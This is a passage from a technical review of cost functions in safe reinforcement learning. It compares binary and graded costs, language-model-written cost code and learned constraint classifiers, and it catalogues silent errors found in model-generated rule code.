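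Their remedy, MICE, is a graded cost that no one has to write. It stores the unsafe states from recent episodes and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them, with a higher cost for a closer resemblance. The weight on this extra cost shrinks during training, so the original cost eventually takes over. The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. They used 10 million training steps, six runs per method and a budget of 25. MICE broke the constraint less than the standard methods and earned similar rewards. Taking the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Adding a constant to every estimate lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the extra cost apparently has to be added to the right states.

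Gao and colleagues did not compare binary with graded costs. Their explanation applies to both, because a learner that minimises over noisy estimates ends up with an estimate that is too low on average. They used error-free costs from the simulator and acknowledge that real costs may be noisy. With cost code, a false alarm would enter the memory as an unsafe state and make neighbouring safe states look dangerous.

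### AutoCost

Researchers were looking for better-shaped cost functions before language models wrote them. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found that CPO and a Lagrangian method both kept violating the constraint even with a budget of 0. Setting the budget below 0 helped CPO but greatly reduced its reward, and it made no difference to the Lagrangian method.

They then tried several hand-written costs based on the change in distance to the nearest hazard:

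- max(d_before − d_now, 0) charges the robot for every approach. CPO stopped violating the constraint but earned little reward, while the Lagrangian method came close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward.
- d_before − d_now, without the maximum, failed with both methods. He and colleagues blame the negative values. The sum also collapses to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, so a robot that starts a metre away, drives over the hazard and stops a metre beyond it pays nothing.
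- A cost of 1 for every step on which the distance doesn't increase nearly eliminated violations and ruined the reward. Under this formula, even standing still costs 1 per step.

These are the kinds of formula that a language model might plausibly write, and each looks sensible on its own.

AutoCost replaces the hand-written formula with a search. Each candidate is a neural network with 41 parameters that maps hazard sensor readings to an extra cost, which the learner adds to the original one. The search starts with 50 random candidates, trains robots with each, keeps the 10% with the fewest true violations and randomly changes their parameters to produce the next generation. The winning cost function led to zero violations in the task used for the search and in others with pillars, a box to push or a car-like robot. With a four-legged robot, it worked only with the Lagrangian method, because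 CPO never learned the task. A map of the winning function shows that it assigns a cost when the robot is next to a hazard, before a violation occurs. A hand-tuned cost with a threefold safety margin also reached zero violations but earned much less reward.

He and colleagues attribute the original failure to indicator costs, but their appendix gives the hazard cost as max(0, R − d), where R is the hazard's radius, which is the depth form. If they used that formula, grading the cost inside the zone is not enough to reach zero violations. The binary and depth costs are both 0 until the agent reaches the boundary. The search would be hard to copy for cost code because it ranks candidates by true violations.

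### What grading asks of the language model

To write the binary cost, a model needs the 0.3 from the rule and the meaning of the sensor readings. A graded cost also requires numbers that the rule doesn't contain.

One problem with a graded cost is that its scale depends on the unit, which can change without anyone noticing. In Push2, the limit of 0.3 metres is a radar reading r of 0.90, so a natural way to write a graded cost is max(0, r − 0.90). By the radar formula, this equals max(0, 0.3 − d)/3, a third of the depth in metres, so the robot could go three times as deep on the same budget. The binary test r > 0.90 avoids this problem because dividing both sides of a comparison by 3 doesn't change the result.

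The usual budget of 25 makes little sense for a depth cost, because a robot that spends all 1,000 steps of an episode at 0.29 metres has a total depth of only 10. Dividing the depth by 0.3 gives a cost between 0 and 1, but it raises that robot's total to only 33, and someone still has to decide how much depth is acceptable.

The designer also chooses the shape of the curve. Squaring the depth is common in control, and it makes the cost of one step at the centre equal to that of 900 steps at 0.29 metres from the centre, instead of 30. For an early cost, the designer must also choose the distance at which it starts. Like the exponential cost exp(−d), an early cost penalises some permitted positions, and the designer accepts these false alarms to get the warning.

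Graded cost code also needs weights when a rule has several parts. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and below 1 metre per second. A binary program can join the two tests with "or". A graded program has to add metres to metres per second, so it needs a weight that sets how bad being 0.1 metres too close is compared with driving 0.1 metres per second too fast. A language model will supply a weight if asked, but the owner never expressed one.

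### Barrier functions for one lane-keeping rule

Wang and colleagues tested whether these choices matter when a language model writes a barrier function. The rule was that a simulated car must stay within a distance e_max of the centre of its lane. They asked models for varied functions φ of the lateral error e, and printed four examples:

- φ₁ = exp(−|e|/e_max) − 1
- φ₂ = (e_max² − e²)/(e_max² + e²)
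- φ₃ = exp(−e²/e_max²) − exp(−1)
- φ₄ = 1 − (|e|/e_max)³

Wang and colleagues then ran their controller with four model-written functions, and the car's path was the same each time. The controller uses φ only to determine whether the car is in the safe set. It estimates the probability that the car will stay there for some time and restricts the steering and acceleration to keep that probability high enough. Two functions with the same sign everywhere are therefore interchangeable. They point out that this is specific to their method and that in ordinary barrier methods such functions can lead to very different behaviour.

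Summed costs are also sensitive to the choice. Suppose a designer turns each function into a cost with max(0, −φ), and the car is at one and a half times the permitted error:

| Function | Cost per step | Steps within a budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| φ₂ | 0.38 | 65 |
| φ₃ | 0.26 | 95 |
| φ₄ | 2.38 | 10 |

All three functions express the same rule, but one of them allows about nine times as many violating steps as another.

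As printed, the first function, φ₁, is 0 at the exact centre of the lane and negative everywhere else, so its safe set is only the centre line. It still meets all three conditions in the prompt, which require φ to be at least 0 at the centre and at most 0 at each edge. If φ₁ was among the four functions tested, it should not have produced the same path as the others, so the formula may contain a misprint. Used as a summed cost, it would penalise the car at almost every permitted position.

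### Choosing a form

A binary cost suits rules where the owner cares whether something happened and can say how often is too often. A budget of 25 steps is easy to interpret, and there are few details for the language model to fill in. The depth cost is a better fit when harm grows with the size of the violation and has a natural unit, as with contact force. Signed scores are best suited to methods that use the sign or the worst moment of an episode. A program should clip a signed score at 0 before summing it.

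If a robot trained on a binary cost keeps clipping the edges of hazards, the simplest remedy is a safety margin. The cost stays binary but starts at, say, 0.45 metres. Xue and colleagues' experiments, which tested model-written cost code directly, support this. Over 17 tasks, the average normalised cost was 0.60 when the prompt asked for a conservative function and 1.51 when it did not, where 1 or less counts as safe. The average reward was also lower with the conservative prompt, at 0.14 rather than 0.17. Margins also leave the robot less space, since a margin of 0.15 metres more than doubles the area of each forbidden circle.

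An early graded cost gives the learner more guidance than a margin, but its total no longer measures how often the robot broke the rule. In AutoCost, the combined cost never came down to the budget of 0, even though the true violations did, so training would have looked like a failure from the combined cost alone. It therefore helps to check whether the robot is within its budget with a binary cost, kept separate from the graded training signal, that counts the steps with d < 0.3 and uses no margin.

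Another option is to update the multiplier λ using the judge's count, but penalise the policy by λ times the graded cost. The budget then still means 25 steps, whatever units the graded cost uses. This no longer solves the original optimisation problem exactly, and it may make the robot more cautious than necessary. It also works only if the graded cost is positive wherever the judge counts a violation. Otherwise, as in the two-action example, the robot can keep committing violations that the graded cost misses. The count then stays over the budget and λ keeps rising, but the robot has no incentive to change its behaviour.

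## Cost code and learned classifiers: what can be read and checked

Most of the cost functions so far have been formulas or programs that a person can read. Learned cost classifiers, the main alternative, are neural networks. Readability is the usual argument for preferring code, but researchers have hardly tested this argument.

### Three learned classifiers

Yang and colleagues built HazardWorld, a benchmark in which an agent collects objects or reaches goals while obeying a written rule. They paid online workers to write the rules, 984 for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some rules limit the number of visits to a place, some set a minimum distance, and some forbid something once something else has happened. The wording varies a lot, and one worker expressed a minimum distance as "the explosion radius of grass is three".

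Their classifier, the *constraint interpreter*, combines the text of the rule with the agent's view, a 7 × 7 grid of cells. It outputs a mask, a grid of the same size with a 1 wherever the interpreter predicts something the rule is about, such as lava, and a 0 elsewhere. A separate network predicts the budget from the text. For rules about past events, an extra layer stores information about where the agent has been. A simple hand-written procedure then counts a violation whenever the agent moves into a cell marked 1.

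To train the interpreter, Yang and colleagues let an agent move at random and used the benchmark's true cost function to supply the correct mask and budget. The method therefore needs violation labels at the start, although the agent's policy later learns from the predicted costs alone.

Lou and colleagues avoided violation labels altogether. In their method, GPT-3.5 condenses the rule to its essential meaning, and a program with ready-made sentence templates describes the agent's situation in words. A smaller language model then converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If h_rule and h_situation are the two embeddings, the cost is

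cost = 1 if cos(h_rule, h_situation) > T, otherwise 0

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The designer has to choose the threshold T, which was 0.4 in a grid world and 0.55 in a version of the robot-and-goal task.

On one layout of the grid world, the classifier flagged 98.0 per cent of violations (its recall), and 89.8 per cent of its flags were real violations (its precision). These figures depend on an extra training step that teaches the embedding model to give similar embeddings to rules that forbid the same thing. Without this step, the classifier missed about 13 per cent of violations instead of 2.

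Precision also depends on how often the agent breaks the rule, which changes during training. Suppose an untrained robot breaks it on 200 of 1,000 steps. A classifier with Lou and colleagues' figures flags 196 of these steps and about 22 (2.8 per cent) of the 800 permitted ones. Now suppose training reduces the violations to 20. If the classifier still flags 2.8 per cent of permitted steps, it catches 19 or 20 violations and raises about 27 false alarms, so more than half of its flags are wrong. The measured cost is about 47. With a budget of 25, the multiplier λ keeps rising even though the robot's 20 violations are within the budget.

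Lou and colleagues found that, on some tasks, their agents broke the rule less often than agents trained on the true cost. They suggest that false alarms had made their agents more cautious.

Neither method was designed for rules such as "You only have 20 HP", where each step on lava removes 3 health points and each step on grass removes 2. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) handles such rules by comparing the rule with the whole history of states and actions. Its classifier, TTCT, converts the history into one embedding and the rule into another. It learns from pairs of a history and a rule that the history breaks. A random agent produced the histories, and a program wrote the rules from templates.

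If the similarity reaches a threshold β, TTCT returns a cost of 1. Otherwise, a further network computes a cost between 0 and 1 for each step to give early warning. TTCT caught 98 per cent of violations with a precision of 81 per cent, so about 19 flags in 100 were false alarms.

Later work applies the idea beyond robots and grid worlds. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) extends the approach of Yang, Lou and their colleagues to agents whose actions are text, with rules such as "Do not reveal private data". *VLM-SAFE* (2025) guides a driving agent with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

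### One flagged state

A cost function can be readable in two senses. It is *transparent* if a person can see why it flagged a particular state, and *auditable* if a person can establish what it does in all relevant states.

Suppose the robot in Push2 gets a cost of 1 when its highest hazard reading is 0.83 and its highest pillar reading is 0.82. The cost function that Xue and colleagues finally accepted has thresholds of 0.85 for hazards and 0.80 for pillars. Only the pillar reading exceeds its threshold, so the pillar test produced the cost. The pillar is 3 × (1 − 0.82) = 0.54 metres away by the radar formula, and the 0.80 threshold corresponds to 0.60 metres. The cost would have been 0 if the robot had been just over 6 centimetres further from the pillar.

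The trace also helps readers judge whether the flag is right. The rule forbids only contact. The pillar's radius is at most 0.3 metres and distances are apparently measured to its centre, so at least 0.24 metres remain for the robot's body and the safety margin. Unless the robot is large, the safety margin triggered the flag, not a collision.

Now suppose a classifier like Lou and colleagues' flags the same state. The condensed rule is "avoid touching pillars", the description is "the robot is close to a pillar", the similarity is 0.61 and T is 0.55. A person can read all of these values, but they don't explain why the similarity is 0.61. The score is calculated by multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the several hundred products. You could list the largest products, but no single position in the embeddings stands for "pillar" or "touching".

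You can still test the classifier by changing the description. If you change it to "the robot is far from a pillar" and the score drops only to 0.58, the classifier is evidently responding more to the topic than to the distance. This is useful, but it covers only two sentences, and the classifier may respond differently to another pair.

The constraint interpreter is somewhat more transparent. If an agent gets a cost for stepping on grass when the rule is about water, a person can see from the mask that the interpreter marked the wrong cells, but not what in the text or the map led to the mistake.

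### From one state to all states

The Push2 function is short enough to audit completely. It returns 0 exactly when every hazard reading is below 0.85 and every pillar reading is below 0.80. This condition covers infinitely many states, and anyone can compare it with the rule.

A rule that needs memory can still be easy to audit. The `NoLavaAfterWater` program depends on three true-or-false values: whether the robot is on lava, whether it is on water, and whether it has touched water before. A person can check all eight combinations by hand, but must also confirm that the record of touching water is reset at the start of each episode. TTCT reads histories of up to 200 steps. With four possible moves at each step, a 200-step history has 4²⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves, a number with 121 digits, so TTCT's developers can only test a sample.

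A function can be auditable without being transparent. Lou and colleagues used 20 rules in each environment. If the templates could produce only 30 different descriptions, there would be 600 pairs of rule and description, and someone could compute every score and check it against T. That would show what the classifier does in every case, but not why it gives the scores it does. The audit would also have to cover the ordinary code that picks the description. For the owner's rule, that code might have to decide at what distance a robot counts as "close", and then the 0.3 metres would be in the template code rather than in the classifier.

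### Comparing and repairing versions

Code makes it easy to see what has changed between two versions. The three Push2 functions that o4-mini wrote differ mainly in two numbers. The last column gives the cost for the state in the example above:

| Version | Hazard threshold | Pillar threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 (0.30 m) | 0.85 (0.45 m) | 0 |
| Second | 0.80 (0.60 m) | 0.75 (0.75 m) | 1, from both tests |
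| Accepted | 0.85 (0.45 m) | 0.80 (0.60 m) | 1, from the pillar test |

If the owner decides that 0.60 metres is too much for pillars, someone can change one number without affecting the hazard test. A learned classifier can't be corrected this way. Raising T from 0.55 to 0.62 would remove the false alarm with a score of 0.61, but also every correct flag with a score between 0.55 and 0.62, for every rule. Training the network on more examples can change all the scores, and it takes longer than editing a number. Dong and colleagues needed about a day on a powerful graphics processor to train TTCT.

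Cost code is also deterministic, so the same state always gets the same cost. A trained classifier with fixed weights is deterministic too, apart from rounding differences between machines. Determinism is therefore an advantage mainly over asking a language model to judge each state afresh, because its answers can vary. Lou and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were worse at predicting costs than the embedding method. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

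A language model can also write different programs from the same prompt, so the training run must use the exact version that a person has checked. The same applies to the condensed rule in Lou and colleagues' method.

### What a reader can miss

Reading a program does not show what is missing from it. The Push2 function uses 32 of the 48 radar readings and correctly ignores the 16 for the box, because the robot is supposed to push the box. If the rule had also forbidden pushing the box at high speed, a function that didn't test for speed would have looked just as complete. A reviewer can find such an omission only by checking the code against each item in the rule and in the list of available quantities.

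Variable names can also mislead. The first Push2 function stores the result of its pillar test in `contact_with_pillar`, which is true whenever a pillar is within 0.45 metres. A small robot at that distance is not touching the pillar, but a reader who trusts the name would conclude that the function detects collisions. The later versions use the accurate name `close_to_pillar`.

A program can match its rule perfectly and still miss violations if the quantity it reads differs slightly from the one that matters. In one of Xue and colleagues' running tasks, the observation contains the robot's speed at the end of each step, but the robot may have gone faster during the step. A function with a threshold 5 per cent below the speed limit still missed two of 100 known violations, and a reader could not have discovered this from the code alone.

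Long programs are harder to check than short ones, and some methods produce long programs by design. In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) have a language model write several cost functions, and people can supply some too. They train an agent briefly with each function, and the language model scores the results. The scores become the weights in a sum of all the functions. The best sum so far goes back into the prompt, so the next functions can build on it.

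Suppose such a sum has three terms, where d is again the distance to the nearest hazard:

cost = 0.5 × (1 if d < 0.3, otherwise 0) + 0.3 × exp(−d) + 0.2 × max(0, 0.5 − d)

Each term is easy to understand, and anyone can work out the cost of a given state, but the function is hard to audit. At 0.29 metres, where the robot breaks the rule, the cost is about 0.77. At 0.31 metres, where it doesn't, the cost is about 0.26. Three permitted steps at 0.31 metres therefore cost slightly more than one violation at 0.29 metres. Few readers would notice this without doing the calculation, and it would be much harder to notice in a sum of ten terms.

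The weights are another problem because a reader can see that a term has a weight of 0.3 but not why. *E2CFD* also adds the finished function to the reward instead of setting a budget for it, which brings back the drawbacks of a fixed penalty.

### Words with no variable behind them

A classifier has an advantage when a rule, such as "Do not reveal private data", uses words that don't correspond to any quantity in the state. A program can search for telephone numbers, but it can't list every sentence that gives away something private. A model trained on language has some chance of recognising a disclosure that nobody anticipated. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used if the observations don't contain or imply the quantities that the rule depends on.

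The experiments with learned classifiers show less of this advantage than one might expect. The grid-world rules are about lava, water and grass, and the simulator stores their locations. Dong and colleagues wrote a checking function by hand for each of their more than 200 rules, so all of them could be expressed as code. Lou and colleagues' templates can only describe what their program detects. If no template mentions that a vase is fragile, the embedding of the description can't reflect it.

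Classifiers can also handle unexpected wordings. Yang and colleagues tested their interpreter on texts absent from its training data. However, a language model that writes code also has to interpret the wording, and a current model should have no trouble with a phrase like "the explosion radius of grass". Classifiers still have the advantage that they can be used with a new rule immediately, while cost code needs a new program and someone to check it.

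Classifiers probably handle numbers poorly. Dong and colleagues' rules include keeping a distance of 0.2, 0.25 or 0.3 from a hazard, almost the same as the robot owner's rule. In code, 0.25 and 0.3 are different thresholds, but TTCT has to use examples to learn that two nearly identical sentences set different boundaries. Its developers report accuracy for all rules together, so their results don't show how well it learned this.

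A system could also combine the two approaches, with a classifier deciding which objects are fragile and a program testing whether the robot is within 0.3 metres of one. A person could audit the distance test completely and would need sampling only to check the judgments about fragility. Yang and colleagues' robot version already divides the work in a similar way, since the interpreter predicts which type of object the rule is about.

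### Claims about interpretability

Researchers on both sides say that their methods can be interpreted, mostly on the basis of pictures or the length of the code.

Wang, Ma and colleagues claim that *E2CFD* is more interpretable than traditional safe reinforcement learning with hand-designed rewards. Their evidence is a set of heat maps of the cost at each position in one task. They kept the hazards in fixed places partly to make such maps easier to interpret. The maps show that the model-assisted function, like the human-designed ones, marks the area around the hazards as dangerous.

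This is a reasonable check, but it isn't evidence that code is easier to understand than a classifier, because any function of position can be drawn as a heat map. He and colleagues drew one for AutoCost's neural network. A heat map also has only two dimensions, while the Push2 function depends on 32 readings. A map of that function would have to fix the positions of all the objects and would show only that arrangement.

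In *E2CFD*, a person reads the generated functions after an automatic check for syntax errors and rejects those that clearly contradict the safety requirement. Wang, Ma and colleagues do not report how many functions the reviewer rejected or how many faulty ones got through. These figures would have been better evidence than the maps.

Dong and colleagues also show heat maps of the cost that TTCT assigns to each step of an episode. Under the rule about health points, steps on lava get a higher cost than steps on grass, in line with the damage they do. Under a rule that allows eight steps on lava, the cost is highest at the eighth. The heat maps cover three selected examples and show which costs the network assigns, but not how it computes them. They matter because no one labelled the graded costs. Training only requires the costs of an episode's steps to add up to a total that another part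 of the network predicts, and no data determine that total. Lou and colleagues make no claim of this kind and leave interpretability to future work.

*Text2Touch* (2025), a study of robot hands with a sense of touch, compares model-written reward functions with a human-written one. The model-written functions used about a tenth as many variables and had a quarter as many lines. Their Halstead volume, a measure of program size based on the number of operators and operands, was an eighth as large. The paper presents this as an improvement in interpretability. Shorter code is usually easier to read, but the study did not test this with readers. The model-written rewards also led to better performance than the human-written one, which suggests that they left out nothing essential. Task performance can't be used to check short cost code in the same way, because it doesn't reveal whether part of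 the rule is missing.

*LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Step E-Commerce Payment Fraud Risk Detection* (2025) concedes that model-written reward functions have some "black-box" behaviour. One of its reward functions multiplies the reward by 1.2 at the first step of a payment check and by 0.9 at the second. The paper explains this as a preference for catching fraud early. That explains why the first multiplier is larger, but not why it is 1.2 rather than 1.1 or 2.

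### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared how well people can understand or check model-written cost code and a learned classifier for the same rules. Xue and colleagues' baselines did not include a learned classifier of rule text, and Wang, Ma and colleagues compared their functions with human-designed ones.

Dong and colleagues came closest to comparing cost code with a learned classifier. They trained agents either on costs predicted by TTCT or on their own hand-written checking functions, which are cost code written by people. Averaged over two tasks and three learning algorithms, agents broke the rule in about 44 per cent of episodes when trained with the hand-written functions and about 24 per cent when trained with TTCT. Rewards were similar or better with TTCT.

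The code defined what counted as a violation, so the comparison does not show that the classifier recognised violations better than the code. The hand-written functions returned a cost only at the step that broke the rule, when the episode also ended, whereas TTCT's graded costs gave a warning beforehand. When Dong and colleagues removed the graded costs, the average rose to about 40 per cent, and TTCT did worse than the hand-written functions in two of the six settings. Most of the benefit therefore came from the early warning, which code can also provide.

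To test readability directly, researchers could take the same rules, plant known errors in the cost code and the classifier for each rule, and measure how many errors reviewers find in a fixed time. The hand-written checking functions would provide the violation labels needed to confirm that each planted error changes the cost.

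## Silent errors in cost code

A *silent error* is a wrong cost from code that runs normally and raises no warning. Unlike a crash, it doesn't stop training and force someone to fix the code. It can be a missed violation, in which the robot breaks the rule but the cost is 0, or a false alarm, in which a permitted state has a nonzero cost.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives examples of crashes and silent errors, all from a January 2024 language model. In a warm-up exercise, the model called a function that didn't exist, `ValidLicenseQ`, so the program couldn't run. For three of the next four rules, the model wrote code that ran and passed as correct although it was wrong, including a check that always came out true.

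Error handling can turn a crash into a silent error. Programmers often wrap a calculation in a `try` block so that a bad input doesn't stop the program. If the handler in a cost function returns 0, every state that the function can't process counts as safe.

### Where the errors enter

The code fragments below use the owner's rule or a close variant of it. All of them run.

The model can misread the rule. Suppose the rule is "Stay 0.3 metres from hazards and pillars", and the model copies the "and" into the code:

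```python
too_close = d_hazard < 0.3 and d_pillar < 0.3
return 1 if too_close else 0
```

The sentence contains two prohibitions, so the test needs `or`. With `and`, the robot incurs a cost only when it is too close to both a hazard and a pillar. A cost function can also mishandle exceptions. If the owner allows the robot near pillars while it is parking, a function that omits the exception raises false alarms, and one that extends it to hazards misses violations.

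The model can also read the wrong variable or the wrong part of a list:

```python
hazards = observation[-47:-31]
return 1 if max(hazards) >= 0.90 else 0
```

In Push2, the hazard readings start 48 places from the end of the observation, but this function starts reading at 47. It therefore leaves out the hazard reading for one of the 16 directions and includes a pillar reading instead. A hazard in the missing direction never produces a cost, while the other 15 directions work properly.

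Sometimes a quantity has the right name but measures the wrong thing. For one of the Wolfram Language rules, about the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station, the model used the built-in function `GeoDistance`, which ignores altitude. The function returns 0 metres for the distance between a point 400 kilometres up and the point on the ground directly below it. A drone with a similar cost function would incur a cost for flying high above a hazard.

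Units and signs are another source of errors:

```python
d = state.hazard_distance_cm
return 1 if d < 0.3 else 0
```

The limit is in metres and the distance is in centimetres, so the robot incurs a cost only within 3 millimetres of a hazard. In one of Xue and colleagues' running tasks, o4-mini correctly applied the speed limit to the absolute value of the velocity. Otherwise, a robot running backwards, whose velocity is negative, could go at any speed without incurring a cost.

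Boundary cases include missing values:

```python
d = state.hazard_distance  # NaN if the sensor fails
return 1 if d < 0.3 else 0
```

NaN stands for "not a number". In Python, testing whether NaN is less than 0.3 returns false, so the cost is 0 when the hazard's position is unknown. The choice between `<` and `<=` hardly matters for distances, because a robot is almost never exactly 0.3 metres from anything, but it matters for counts. Yang and colleagues' rule that an agent may walk on lava up to five times needs the test `steps > 5`. With `steps >= 5`, the fifth step counts as a violation even though the rule permits it.

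Finally, the code can match the owner's words but not a case that the owner took for granted:

```python
d = distance(robot.position, nearest_hazard.position)
return 1 if d < 0.3 else 0
```

Suppose the hazard is a vase and the robot is pushing a box. The robot can stay 0.6 metres from the vase while the box knocks it over. The owner assumed the rule would cover anything the robot pushes. The Push2 rule also mentions only the robot, which is probably what the benchmark's designers intended but would be a mistake in a living room. Comparing the code with the sentence won't reveal this kind of error, because the two agree.

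### The mismatch in the first Push2 function

The first Push2 function contains a silent error of the first kind, a misread instruction. Its hazard threshold has no safety margin, although the prompt asked for one and the function's comments describe it as conservative. The comment next to the threshold is "exact 0.3 m". The pillar threshold does have a margin, according to its comment.

The hazard test follows the rule but leaves out the margin that the prompt asked for. The margin matters because a robot moving fast 0.35 metres from a hazard may be unable to stop in time, and the function marks this state as safe.

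The function ran without errors and checked that the observation was long enough. It had presumably also flagged all 100 known violations that Xue and colleagues kept for testing, since their procedure checks those first. They noticed a problem only because the function flagged 2 per cent of the recorded safe states, below the 10 to 30 per cent they wanted.

This percentage could not show which of the two tests was too lenient. The feedback to the model contained the percentage and a request for a more conservative function, but did not mention hazards. The model then widened both margins, including the existing one for pillars, and the new function flagged 40 per cent of the safe states. A person could have found the exact cause in a minute by comparing the hazard threshold with the prompt.

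### Error rates in rule-to-code work

No one appears to have measured how often model-written cost functions contain silent errors. The available error rates come from other tasks that turn rules into code, and they vary greatly with the difficulty of the rule and the detail in the prompt.

*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) studied code for construction safety. Three small models each wrote Python scripts for the same 150 requests, such as a tool to check whether a trench needs protection. Of the 450 scripts, 384 ran (85.3 per cent), and 174 of those (45.3 per cent) gave results that violated US safety regulations or relied on faulty logic.

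| Model | Scripts that ran | Silent errors among those |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.0% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.3% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 94.7% | 56.3% |

The model whose scripts ran most often also had the highest rate of silent errors. One of the models wrote a script that compared the weight of two workers, 360 pounds, with the strength of a scaffold plank, 500 pounds, and classified the plank as safe. The regulations require a plank to hold four times the intended load, or 1,440 pounds. Another script required protection for trenches in a certain soil only if they were more than 10 feet deep, a threshold that isn't in the regulations, and so classified a trench exactly 10 feet deep as safe.

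A third script correctly rejected a guardrail, but for the wrong reason. It compared an invented guardrail strength of 500 newtons with the weight of an invented 70-kilogram worker, although the regulations require 890 newtons regardless of the worker's weight. With a worker of 51 kilograms or less, the script would have approved the same guardrail. A test that checked only the verdict would have missed this error.

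The 45 per cent figure is a poor estimate for cost code. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the requests in the roles of a safety manager, a foreman and a worker, and many requests left out necessary information by design. The models were prompted to invent any missing values so that the scripts could run. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the results, without access to the text of the regulations. Two software developers checked 90 scripts and largely agreed with its judgments, but they weren't safety specialists. Much better models have also appeared since the study. Still, the study clearly shows that code that runs can be wrong about half the time.

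AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a system that intervenes when an agent is about to break a rule. Its checks are the work most similar to binary cost functions. OpenAI's o1 wrote them as Python functions that return true for a violation. The checks stopped 87 per cent of the risky cases for an agent that runs code and 96 per cent for a household robot. They also prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

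Some of the checks were too narrow. One was meant to protect critical configuration files but covered only the files named in the prompt's examples. Another enforced a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour in fog or rain, but only in the fast lane. A third, meant to keep unsuitable objects off the stove, did not flag a kettle full of wine as dangerous.

Other checks were too rigid. For the rule "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", the model wrote a check that blocked all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A driving rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written version adjusted the car's following and passing distances. The paper does not make clear how often the checks stopped harmless actions. It calls the 96 per cent "precision", although this is the share of risky cases that the checks stopped. The 71 per cent "recall"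 seems to come from a comparison with harmless tasks.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) reports both faults in rules written by GPT-5, a newer model. A rule about putting a metal fork in the microwave missed other dangerous objects, while a rule that a microwave may cause a fire was so general that it risked false alarms. These rules were plain text for an agent to interpret, so the faults aren't specific to code. They probably arise when a model has to infer a rule's scope from a few examples.

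### Statutes, benefits and newer models

Laws are a harder test than a distance rule because the exceptions can be in separate documents. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) wrote a program by hand to apply the rules that determine whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. Bae compared its results with the status that 1,677 listed companies had reported, covering 10,901 company-years. The two agreed in 89.1 per cent of cases. Most of the disagreements Bae examined seemed to come from missing facts rather than from misreading the law.

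One provision, which appears only in an appendix to an amendment, let companies keep their old status until March 2018. Including it in the program raised agreement with the records for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent.

Part of the provision can also be read in two ways, which gave different results in 189 company-years. The companies' reports supported Bae's reading in 130 of them. If Bae had graded other programs only against the hand-written one, a program that repeated any misreading in it would have counted as correct. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote programs from different selections of the law. For three of them, the benefit of retrieving the relevant provisions looked smaller when Bae graded the programs against the companies' records instead of the hand-written program.

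In other legal work, too, code that runs is often wrong. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that when Claude translated legal reasoning for a logic solver and had a chance to repair faulty programs, it produced no invalid code, but 25.5 per cent of its classifications were wrong. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that results improved sharply with model size, and that OpenAI's o3 did best when it translated tax statutes without an expert's version to work from. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments with US food and health benefits, in which models did better with detailed prompts and simple logic.

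Recent models can code simple rules correctly. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model turned one sentence of policy into code five times. All five programs passed six hidden test cases, two of them only after a syntax repair. The sample is tiny, but a current model would probably also get "less than 0.3 metres" right. The greater risks for cost code are likely to be exceptions to a rule, unstated assumptions and misinterpreted numbers in the observation.

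Asking the model again may not help. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), models translated logic, scheduling and planning problems into formal programs for a solver. In logic and planning, nearly all the wrong programs ran without errors, so giving the model the solver's error messages brought no improvement. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was right about 77 per cent of the time on 500 difficult logic problems. When it translated each problem three times, its answers differed on only 7, so it got more than a hundred problems wrong every time. Several cost functions from the same prompt could likewise agree because they share a mistake.

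### How the errors of code and classifiers differ

A mistake in cost code affects every state of a certain kind. If a function has no test for pillars, it misses every collision with a pillar throughout training. A learned classifier is more likely to fail on only some states of that kind. It may work for most collisions but fail when the pillar is partly hidden or the description uses an unusual word. Retraining can change which states the classifier gets wrong, and the robot can enter new misclassified states as its behaviour changes.

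Vaccarino and colleagues found an example of the first pattern in Planetarium, a benchmark of planning problems. Two defects in how the benchmark turned formal problems into text made exactly half of the 6,172 problems in one group inconsistent with their reference solutions. Correcting the defects removed 90 per cent of the apparent mistakes of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 in that group, and 84 per cent of Sonnet's.

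An overall accuracy figure can hide such an error. Suppose a test set has 1,000 states, of which 40 are too close to a hazard and 10 involve contact with a pillar. A cost function that checks for hazards perfectly but ignores pillars is right in 990 states, an accuracy of 99 per cent. A classifier that is wrong in 5 per cent of the states of each kind has an accuracy of only 95 per cent, even though it detects most pillar contacts.

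| | Accuracy | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without a pillar test | 99% | 10 | 0 |
| Classifier | 95% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |

The code has higher accuracy, but it never detects contact with a pillar. A separate figure for each kind of violation would reveal this, as long as pillar contact is counted as its own kind.

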